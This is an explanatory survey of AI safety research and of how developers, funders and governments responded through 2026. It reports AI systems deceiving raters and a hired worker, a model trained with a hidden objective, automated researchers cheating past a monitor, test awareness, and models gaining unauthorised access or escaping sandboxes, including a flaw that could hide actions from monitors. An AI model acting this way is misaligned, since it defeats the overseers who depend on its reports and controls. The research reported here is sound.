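RLHF depends on people being able to tell which answer is better. In one of the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The person comparing the clips could not see the difference and rewarded this behavior.

Amodei and his colleagues had described a mild version of this problem, in which people have no time to inspect a robot's work. A superintelligence would be much harder to supervise, because people might not understand its work however long they studied it. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) concluded that RLHF would not scale to such systems. Scalable oversight is research on how people can supervise work they cannot judge alone, usually with help from other AI systems.

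In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a debate between two AI systems with a human judge. Suppose the debaters disagree about the result of a calculation with 1,000 steps. The judge asks each for its result at step 500. If they agree there, the mistake comes later, and if they don't, it comes earlier. About ten such questions narrow the dispute to a single step, which a person can check. Many important questions don't divide up this neatly, and a dishonest debater may be able to spread its error over many steps that each look reasonable.

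Researchers also studied what a strong model learns from a supervisor that makes mistakes. In December 2023 OpenAI used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to label training examples for GPT-4, as a stand-in for people supervising a model more capable than themselves. The researchers compared the weak model's score with the strong model's score when trained on correct labels, and measured how much of that gap the strong model recovered when trained on the weak model's labels. If the weak model scores 60 on a task, and the strong one scores 90 with correct labels and 75 with weak labels, it has recovered half the gap. With a change to training that let GPT-4 keep its confident answers when they conflicted with the labels, it typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks, which was better than its supervisor but well below GPT-4 trained on correct labels.

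In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents propose and test ideas for training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision, and the agents outperformed human researchers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, which announced the work in April 2026, uses "scalable oversight" for the whole problem of aligning models smarter than people. In experiments of this kind, researchers can tell how well a method worked because somebody has the correct answers, but often nobody would have them with a real superintelligence.

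### Looking inside the network

Bostrom argued that good behaviour proves little, because a machine with bad aims would also behave well while it was weak. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability hope to avoid relying on behaviour by working out what calculations a network performs. They can easily access the network's weights, but these are billions of unlabelled numbers.

In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI began publishing studies that traced small groups of connected neurons in image networks, such as those that detect curves. They also found that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers later dealt with this by training an additional network, called a sparse autoencoder, that describes the model's activity at each moment as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Training penalises the autoencoder both for inaccuracy and for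 using too many features at once. Many of the resulting features match something a person can name.

In May 2024 Anthropic found millions of such features in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its chatbot models, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers held that feature at a high value, the model mentioned the bridge in answers on almost any subject. This was good evidence that the feature affects what the model writes, rather than merely appearing alongside mentions of the bridge.

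In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that turns a model's internal activity into readable text. The company used it to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found signs that the model recognised a test in 16 to 26 percent of benchmark transcripts, but in less than 1 percent of transcripts from real use. Testers need to know this and can't reliably learn it from the model's answers alone, though recognising a test is not deception and many benchmarks look artificial. The translations may be wrong, so researchers have to check them against what happens when they change the activity.

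### Testing for dangerous abilities

If people get only one chance with a sufficiently powerful system, they need to know when systems are approaching that level of power. Developers and outside testers therefore look for abilities such as breaking into computers, helping someone make a biological weapon or operating for long periods on their own. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the group that later became METR tested whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself to new computers. It could not, but in one exercise it sought help with a test meant to keep out bots by telling a worker hired online that it had poor eyesight.

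The tests have become much harder. The British government's AI Security Institute uses a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so later that month.

A success like this shows that a model has an ability, but a failure is weaker evidence that it lacks one, because better instructions or tools might have brought the ability out. Bostrom also thought a machine might fail on purpose. Testing can also be dangerous, as when agents taking a test of this kind attacked Hugging Face.

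### Faults made on purpose

Before language models, nobody could study a treacherous turn, because no machine was capable of one. Researchers now train models to have a particular fault and study how it develops, whether tests reveal it, and whether further training removes it. They call these models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists use to study disease.

In March 2025 Anthropic described a model it had trained to pursue the hidden objective of doing whatever reward models mistakenly score highly. The training material listed many such mistakes, all invented. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so the model added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. The three that could examine its weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could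 only talk to the model, failed.

The experiment suggests that outside testers may need more than chat access to a model. It doesn't show how often such objectives arise by accident, and a fault that researchers plant might be easier to find than one that develops during ordinary training. Emergent misalignment is closer to an accidental fault, because nobody trains the model to misbehave so broadly.

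A newer field, AI control, asks how people could safely use a model that might be working against them.

### Counting the change

Two data sets published in 2026 give some idea of how far the research has moved. For one, researchers had a language model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted at the three main machine learning conferences since 2019, and it classified 2,328 of them (4.2 percent) as AI safety. The number of safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 to 101 in 2023, 370 in 2024 and 999 in 2026, although one of the three conferences had not yet taken place that year. Their share of accepted papers rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026.

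| Topic | Papers, 2019–2026 | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training, including RLHF | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 13% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 2% |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1% |
| AI control | 9 | 0.4% |
| Model organisms | 5 | 0.2% |

Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Much of the growth in papers has come from outside the organisations and funders that specialise in AI safety. Five of the nine papers from 2019 were linked to one of these organisations or funders, compared with 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 that the researchers could check.

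These figures leave out preprints, company reports and blog posts, where much of the work on safety appears. The five papers on model organisms clearly understate that topic's influence, and MIRI never published most of its mathematics at these conferences. Since the count begins in 2019, it can't be used to tell whether agent foundations shrank or other topics grew. The total also depends heavily on what counts as safety research. Toner and Acharya found thousands of papers from before 2022 by including work on image classifiers that the newer count mostly excludes.

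Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, used a simpler test, searching for papers that contain the phrase "AI safety" or "safe AI". Of the 608 papers they analysed, about 82 percent had appeared since the start of 2021. Part of that rise may reflect the phrase's popularity, but all the counts show rapid recent growth.

The other data set from 2026 goes back further, listing 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, such as the founding of an institute, a grant or an important paper. Foundations and strategy, which include agent foundations and philosophical work on humanity's future, fall from 67 percent of events in 2005–2013 to 6 percent in 2024–2026. Technical safety work rises to about 60 percent.

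The 67 percent is six events out of nine. For the last period, the list has 82 events apart from grants, and 6 percent of 82 would be about five. The amount of recorded work on foundations may therefore have hardly changed while everything else grew. This comparison is uncertain because the compiler searched recent years much more thoroughly than early ones. The list also dates MIRI to 2005, five years after Yudkowsky founded it. A fall in the share of work on foundations is believable, but the percentages are too imprecise to show its size.

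### MIRI changes its mission

MIRI made agent foundations its main work in 2013, but from 2017 to 2020 it concentrated on new alignment research that involved much more engineering. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this effort had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. MIRI spent the next few years looking for another plan.

Malo Bourgon (2024), MIRI's new chief executive, announced in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that MIRI would put policy and public communication ahead of research. He thought it very unlikely that alignment researchers would make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. Some of his colleagues had been more impressed by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than they expected, so they thought dangerous AI might need few further discoveries. But the public and politicians had taken the risk more seriously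 than MIRI had predicted. At a US Senate forum, for example, the majority leader opened by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was.

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described the new goal as an agreement between governments to stop frontier AI development "for a very long time". A later MIRI post on its communications strategy stated the objective more bluntly: "Shut it down". MIRI kept some technical research going. One colleague disagreed with the change and argued in a footnote to Bourgon's announcement that research was what MIRI did best, and that officials and laboratories needed stronger technical evidence more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

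### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the same models. It thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade, but was optimistic about solving the alignment problem, partly because researchers could already study many of its parts in existing models. In July 2023 it set up a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and by Jan Leike, and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning a superintelligence. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by that July.

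The plan was to build an automated alignment researcher, a system about as good at this work as a person, and run it at a very large scale. People would use scalable oversight to train it, search its behaviour and internal activity for problems, and test the whole process on models they had deliberately misaligned. Leike said in an interview that he did not know how to align a system vastly smarter than people, and that nobody else did either. He thought it was substantially easier to align the next model, which could then help align the one after.

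This plan depends on gradual progress, because each model has to be close enough to the next to help with it. It also depends on each step working. If every step has a 95 percent chance of success and nobody notices or repairs a failure, ten steps in a row succeed only about 60 percent of the time. How hopeful people can be about the plan therefore depends on whether they expect to catch most failures or expect the important ones to stay hidden.

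Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), published in *Fortune*, cited half a dozen anonymous sources who said the team had never received anything close to the promised share. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. One source said the company had never explained how to calculate the 20 percent, so it could have meant a fifth of the computing power every year or almost nothing until the fourth year.

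OpenAI said it would integrate the team's work more deeply with its other research, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who ran the company, wrote that they wanted a tight feedback loop and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean that they would emphasize testing models in development much more than theoretical ways to make future ones safe. The episode shows how easily a company can neglect long-term research that competes with its products for chips. It barely tested the plan itself, since the team had less than a year and only part of the resources. Leike went to Anthropic, where he and others continued with a similar plan.

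### Automated alignment researchers

In August 2026 Anthropic published the most complete attempt so far to automate alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to correct in small language models, including flattery, deception, reward hacking and giving in to prompts designed to get around safety training. Five agents worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on a single chip, looked at the scores and started again.

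The score measures how much of the distance to perfect performance a method covers. If a method raises a model from 0.6 to 0.9 on a test where 1 is perfect, it closes 75 percent of the gap. The agents had to improve results on three to five tests at once, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean. A method that closes 90 percent of the gap on two tests and none on a third therefore scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60 percent. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

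The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. The leading methods also worked on a test the agents had not seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. 28 people with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

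This is less impressive than it sounds, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best result came from about 150 attempts, some of which would score well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the contest as a direct comparison. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap, while the human proposals closed an average of 20 percent. The agents' lead over the best human proposal was 20 percent. Cost may be a more useful comparison, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run and the researchers paid people $150.

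Anthropic also tried a case closer to Leike's plan. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released version of Opus 4.8. Anthropic did not test whether such improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. That matters because OpenAI found that attempts to cheat became more common as such training continued.

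The automated researchers sometimes cheated too. A monitor found attempts in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, or 2.4 percent. The monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, and it relied on the agents writing their intentions in their reasoning. Anthropic warns that future models might not do this.

### What a benchmark can measure

Bourgon raised a serious objection to most of this research in the announcement, writing that MIRI sees the field as "mostly working on topics orthogonal to the core difficulties", or as assuming those difficulties away. Researchers can publish a paper on flattery because they can count flattering answers, but it is harder to measure whether a model much cleverer than they are is deceiving them, which is what the older writers worried about.

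Chen and colleagues chose their ten faults partly because public tests for them already existed. They contrast these faults with problems such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't reveal, where a person could accept a wrong result without noticing. Suppose a model tells 1,000 lies and a test can recognise 900 of them. Training against the test could produce a perfect score and make the model seem safer, even though it still told the 100 lies that nobody could recognise.

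People who favour experiments reply that theory without systems to test had made little progress. MIRI worked on the problem for longer than anyone, and Bourgon concedes that nobody had made much progress, "including at MIRI". Its researchers proved interesting theorems, but they never found a satisfactory way to make even an idealised agent allow itself to be switched off. Experiments have produced methods that developers use every day and have revealed behaviour that no theory had predicted, such as emergent misalignment.

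MIRI's record is weaker evidence for experiments than this reply suggests. The programme that Soares said had largely failed was the one with more engineering, and MIRI responded by asking governments to stop AI development, which isn't evidence for or against theory. Theory and experiments can also both fail if a problem is hard enough. The reply is strongest as practical advice, because people who have to make the next model safe can't wait for a complete theory.

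The two sides disagree mainly about whether the faults of weak models resemble those of much stronger ones. A method that works on a model 4.7 times as large provides a little evidence that they do, but no experiment can settle the question for a superintelligence before one exists. Researchers can still get closer to that case by hiding the answer from the people or models doing the work, as OpenAI did when it had GPT-2 supervise GPT-4 and Anthropic did in its experiment with chocolate recipes.

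## How did developers, funders and governments respond?

Developers, funders and governments all have to judge whether experience with weak models prepares people for much stronger ones. If AI will change the world in one abrupt step, it makes sense to do as much as possible beforehand, because there will be no time to correct mistakes. If it improves in many small steps, people can use each system, see what goes wrong and fix the next one. The large developers now openly rely on improvement being gradual, and most government rules depend on it too.

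### Learning by releasing

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, OpenAI said it had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive at a single moment, when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On the older view, a company can only practise for the decisive moment, so it treats weak systems with more caution than their abilities seem to need. OpenAI gave its decision to withhold GPT-2 as an example. On the newer view, a company learns how to make the next system safe by watching people use the present one, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment. OpenAI added that whether people saw the release of ChatGPT as harmful or as a chance to learn depended on which kind of progress they expected.

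Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led policy research at OpenAI, disputed this history. According to Fortune (2025), he said the company had released GPT-2 in stages and shared what it learned at each one, which made the release an early case of iterative deployment. The record mostly supports him, although OpenAI did not announce its policy of staged release until three months after it published the first version.

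OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* had already argued that a gradual transition would give people and institutions time to adapt and to pass laws while the stakes were fairly low. That is a reason to want gradual progress, while the 2025 statement claims that progress is in fact gradual. A company can spread out the public's experience of AI by releasing models often, but this can't remove a discontinuity in the technology, if there is one ahead.

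In *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, MIRI complained that OpenAI hadn't explained what it meant by "continuous" and that its plan for superintelligence relied on unproven assumptions. The first complaint is fair, because Davidson's forecast of a takeoff lasting a few years is also continuous, yet it leaves little time to learn from each release.

A company can also learn from use without releasing anything to the public. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described a model trained for very long tasks that had failed, while OpenAI's own staff were using it, in ways the company's tests had missed. The company stopped their access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole runs and then restored limited access. OpenAI took this as support for iterative deployment. The episode is good evidence that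 tests alone miss failures, but weaker evidence for wide release, since the company found these failures among a small number of users.

### Continuous in what?

Google DeepMind stated its assumptions more exactly. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume "approximate continuity", meaning that AI's general abilities will not jump far ahead when the inputs to its development (computing power, data and research effort) grow gradually. They do not assume that progress will be gradual in calendar time, because AI systems that do research could make those inputs grow much faster.

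Suppose that every tenfold increase in inputs raises a model's score on some broad test by ten points. Computing power for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, so a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. If automated research cut that to two months, the score would rise ten times as fast. Progress would still be continuous in DeepMind's sense, because each gain would match the increase in inputs, but anyone whose plans assumed the old pace would be far too late. Shah and colleagues propose having AI do much of the safety work as well, so that the effort spent on preparing grows along with the abilities. This only works if people can trust or check the AI that does the safety work.

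They can tolerate some surprises, as long as these are rare, confined to one narrow skill and not so large that a model goes from hopeless to reliable in one step. The evidence they review is fairly encouraging. One study extrapolated broad test scores across a tenfold increase in computing power and was off by at most 20 percentage points. In the research on emergent abilities, they found only a few cases where a model went from guessing to more than 90 percent correct, such as GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems. The two cases they describe in detail each involved an increase in computing power of about tenfold or more. A developer that tests its models at smaller intervals should therefore usually see an ability coming, if it tests for that ability.

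Because of this assumption, DeepMind's plan only has to cover systems that could plausibly appear over the next few increases in scale, and it leaves the new risks of superintelligence to later research. In 2001 Yudkowsky had asked designers to prepare for a machine that might reach superintelligence within hours. Shah and colleagues accept that their approach would be in trouble in that case. They write that if developers went in one step from chatbots to a system that made all human work obsolete, there would very likely be a major problem that nobody had foreseen.

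### Promises with a threshold

If abilities grow step by step, a company can promise to add protections when a model reaches a given level. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy consisted of "if, then" commitments. For example, if a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, the company would have to protect it better against misuse and theft. Anthropic evidently expected to have more than one chance to get these protections right, since it defined the nearer levels in detail and deliberately left the later ones vague, hoping to fill them in once it had a better idea of the models concerned.

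*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the AI policy research institute GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union drew on these frameworks. The policy also affected Anthropic's own products. In May 2025 the company activated its third level of protection, which includes programs that scan questions and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons.

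In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains that the company had found it much harder than expected to tell whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. A long trial in a real laboratory, which Anthropic had supported, was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finish there are stronger models. Gradual progress adds to the difficulty because, unlike a large jump, it leaves a long period in which people can reasonably disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

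The other main reason was competition. Anthropic argued that if it stopped to build protections while its rivals carried on, less careful developers would take the lead. A single company might also be unable to provide some of the stronger protections, such as security good enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model. Anthropic now lists these as recommendations for the whole industry. The company itself promises to keep its existing protections, publish a roadmap of non-binding safety goals, and report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

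Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change but came to see it more favourably. The old promise was weaker than many people believed, because a footnote added in its second version allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. The promise also gave the company a reason not to notice that it had reached a threshold, since noticing would be very expensive. They think being open about this is better than keeping a promise that nobody would honour. But a company that stops work sends a much stronger warning than one that publishes a worrying report and carries on, and Anthropic still mostly evaluates itself.

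Anthropic's old policy had a threshold for a model that could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. The new policy replaced that threshold and the next one with a single threshold, for AI that fits two years of progress at the earlier rate into one, and so removed the earlier warning. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level researcher threshold, but said that the possibility was becoming hard to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like.

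### The pauses of 2026

Within six months, companies did pause. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it was still developing. The framework required it to slow the work until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing one of its models for such a reason.

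Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a broader halt, which the company also linked to the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic reported its own pauses at the end of the month. Its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during hacking tests, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case that the British AI Security Institute reported.

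| When (2026) | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the July attack | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| After the July attack | OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| After the July disclosures | Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks |
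| From 20 September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days |

Sam Altman presented OpenAI's decision as keeping its word. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes him as writing that the company had always said it would act if abilities were outstripping safety. This is partly right, because the framework did impose conditions on Astra before anyone outside the company had used it. But the two-week halt followed a break-in at another company and covered more than Astra. In February Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, yet it paused anyway, as it had said in April it remained free to do. The incidents predict what the companies did at least as well as their written policies do.

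The companies also decided for themselves when it was safe to go on. OpenAI first said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. Twenty-five days later, *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model had reached that level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI was rewriting the framework during the same weeks. It did use the delay to move risky work into better isolated computers and extend its monitoring, which it estimates adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used for customers, went after forbidden targets in 56 percent of trials, and Astra did so in none.

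Despite these changes, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. This time, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research computers. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the agents escaped from restricted environments, reached the live internet and found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), one of them could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its safeguards for customers,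 but the two groups had not checked this.

All of these pauses were short, and most covered only some of a company's training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that most of Anthropic's reinforcement learning had resumed by the time the public heard of the pause. The pauses show that a developer will give up a few weeks of work after a serious incident. Anthropic's argument about competition concerned a harder case, in which one company stops for many months while its rivals continue. An essay on OpenAI's website promises that the company will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but it also says that broader interventions are required.

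### Where the money came from

For years, most of the outside money for this research came from one foundation, Open Philanthropy. It gave $1.19 million to technical work on AI safety in 2015, $6.56 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017. Most of the 2017 increase was a single $30 million grant to OpenAI for general support, so it is a poor measure of how much research was going on. The foundation's giving reached $81.7 million in 2021 and was about $28 million in 2024. Annual totals like these vary a lot because a foundation may record a multi-year grant in the year it approves it.

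Relying on a few donors was risky. The FTX Future Fund, financed by a cryptocurrency exchange, announced about $160 million in funding when it started in 2022. It had paid out $18.7 million in named grants for AI safety by the time the exchange collapsed that November, and some recipients had to give money back.

Grants for research on AI governance grew 46-fold, from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. Measuring from 2018 exaggerates the growth. In 2019 Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University. That is more than the total for governance grants from 2020 to 2023 in the same data, so funding for policy predates ChatGPT.

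Governments began funding AI safety work in 2023. Britain has put about $159 million into its AI institute and related research, and another $74 million into a programme at ARIA, its agency for advanced research. Smaller sums from Canada, Australia and two American agencies bring the total to about $320 million, slightly more than Open Philanthropy's recorded giving over the previous decade. The two amounts are not strictly comparable, since government figures are often budgets for future years. Investors have also put about $268 million into companies that sell AI security and safety tools.

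The work being funded changed along with the funders. A foundation that takes a remote possibility seriously can pay for mathematics about machines that don't exist. Governments have mostly paid for institutes that test models, which they could hardly have done before there were models worth testing. None of these sums include what developers spend on their own safety staff and computers. Interpretability is the largest topic in the conference papers, but recorded grants for it come to only about $1 million because companies and universities do most of that work from their own budgets.

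### Why the European Union counts calculations

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

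The number of calculations needed to train a model is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of tokens in the training text. For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights and 300 billion tokens, that gives about 3 × 10^23, or one thirtieth of the threshold. Estimates for GPT-4 are around 2 × 10^25, twice the threshold. Legislators chose this measure because nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose model might do, but a developer knows the number of calculations before training starts. The number also tends to rise with ability, as one would expect from the scaling laws. A limit on calculations therefore relies on much the same assumption of continuity as DeepMind's plan.

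The measure becomes less reliable over time. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer could match a model at the threshold two years later with an eighth of the calculations, and the presumption would not apply to the new model. The European Commission can respond by moving the threshold or designating a particular model, but only after someone has noticed the model.

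The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2026. It can demand documents, examine a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Amendments agreed in 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as software for hiring, but left those for general-purpose models in place. Developers of models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

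Some of the older fears appear in this law. Its preamble mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. The code of practice for complying with the law lists loss of control as one of four risks that developers must always assess, along with hacking, manipulation and weapons of mass destruction.

### A common report and two new names

The governments that met at the British summit in 2023 also commissioned a shared review of the evidence. The first full *International AI Safety Report*, written by 96 experts under Yoshua Bengio, appeared in January 2025. It covers only general-purpose AI, on the grounds that this kind had advanced especially fast and that people understood its risks less well than those of AI built for one task. This limit also made the report possible, because advisers nominated by thirty countries could agree far more easily on what existing models did in tests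 than on how a superintelligence would behave. The report recorded expert views on loss of control that ranged from implausible to likely.

Gradual progress did not reassure Bengio and his colleagues. They pointed out that cheating with AI at schools and universities went from negligible to widespread within a year, even though the models had improved step by step. They described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may impose useless measures if they act early, or respond too late if they wait for proof.

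In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on threats such as weapons, hacking and crime rather than bias or freedom of speech. In June the American government turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and presented the change as a move away from regulation. The word "safety" had become associated with restrictions that both governments wanted to avoid. Much of the institutes' work continued. The British institute still tests the strongest models before or soon after release, and it opened a fund for alignment research a few months after the change. The American centre kept voluntary testing agreements with developers but put more emphasis on national security and foreign models.

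### If progress were abrupt

Someone who expects a sudden jump in abilities could object that nearly all these measures depend on each model being only a little stronger than the last. Tests before release help if a dangerous model is too weak to do serious harm during the test. Frameworks that leave their highest levels undefined are useless if a company skips a level. Shah and colleagues more or less concede this, writing that adequate protection would be economically infeasible if abilities became wholly unpredictable.

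Some measures would still help if AI advanced abruptly. A limit on the computation used in training applies before anyone knows what a model can do, so it would catch a sudden gain from a much larger training run, but not one from a clever idea that works on ordinary computers. Better protection against theft would help however a model gained its abilities, and so would monitors that can stop an agent. Measures like MIRI's proposal to stop development altogether, before there is proof of danger, would suit an abrupt advance best. But if MIRI is wrong about the danger, the world would give up a great deal for nothing, and governments that have found modest rules difficult are unlikely to agree to a halt without a frightening incident.

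Even steady progress can outpace these rules. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could first impose fines on developers of general-purpose models in August 2026. If the length of task that AI can manage doubles every seven months, as METR first estimated, it grows more than 500-fold in that time. The Act also mainly covers models that a company puts on the market, and OpenAI did not intend to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. California now requires large developers to report regularly on catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and Anthropic's new risk reports cover such models if the company judges that they add significant risk. Both arrangements depend on the company knowing what its models are doing, and OpenAI did not know this in July.

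## Does concern about catastrophe displace concern about present harms?

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI names four risks that developers must always assess, and discrimination, job losses and surveillance are not among them. Many people who study these harms argue that talk of extinction has drawn effort away from them. This distraction argument combines claims about public concern, research and government regulation, any of which could be true without the others.

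### The critics' case

The complaint that concern about catastrophe displaces concern about present harms is older than ChatGPT. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study from August 2022, one participant said that books by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark had "wonderful stories" in them, which made catastrophe easy to talk about but didn't mean that the greatest risk lay there.

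In June 2023, about a month after the one-sentence statement on extinction, *Nature* published an editorial called "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its editors argued that portraying AI as an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to develop it and investors to fund it, which helps technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. They also objected that a small group of executives and technologists dominated the debate.

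Timnit Gebru, who helped write *Stochastic Parrots*, and the philosopher Émile Torres made a more sweeping criticism in 2024. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they think motivate much of the effort to build AGI. They trace this thinking to the British and American eugenics movements of the twentieth century. DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, says on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* that the movement to build AGI harms marginalised groups and centralises power while using the language of "safety" to "evade accountability".

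Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* calls the label a "purportedly essential" idea and doubts that it explains anything. An idea with an ugly history may also still be correct. Gebru and Torres's practical advice does not depend on that history. They urge researchers to work on defined tasks, for which people can develop safety protocols. An engineer can test whether a program reads X-rays accurately, but nobody can list every use of a system that is supposed to do everything. Drexler's collection of limited services would have had much the same advantage.

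Talk of powerful machines can also hide the people behind them. *Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) studied 31 prominent texts about AI, including 13 by enthusiasts and 10 by people who feared catastrophe. It found that these debates often treat AI as an agent and obscure the role of the humans who develop it. If people say that "AI" has replaced a firm's clerks, for example, they may not ask which manager made the decision. Gebru makes a similar point about the poorly paid workers on whom the industry depends, telling TIME that many people want to imagine "there are no humans involved".

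*AI going rogue?* (2026), a review of peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, offers the most systematic support for the charge that extinction is speculative. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil searched two large databases in September 2024 and found 233 items. After removing duplicates and checking abstracts, they examined 110 papers more closely and kept 81. Almost none of the 81 discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, data centres, investment and politics. Some defined dangerous AI as conscious or self-aware without showing how a machine could become either. Many gave probabilities or dates for events that nobody knows how to predict.

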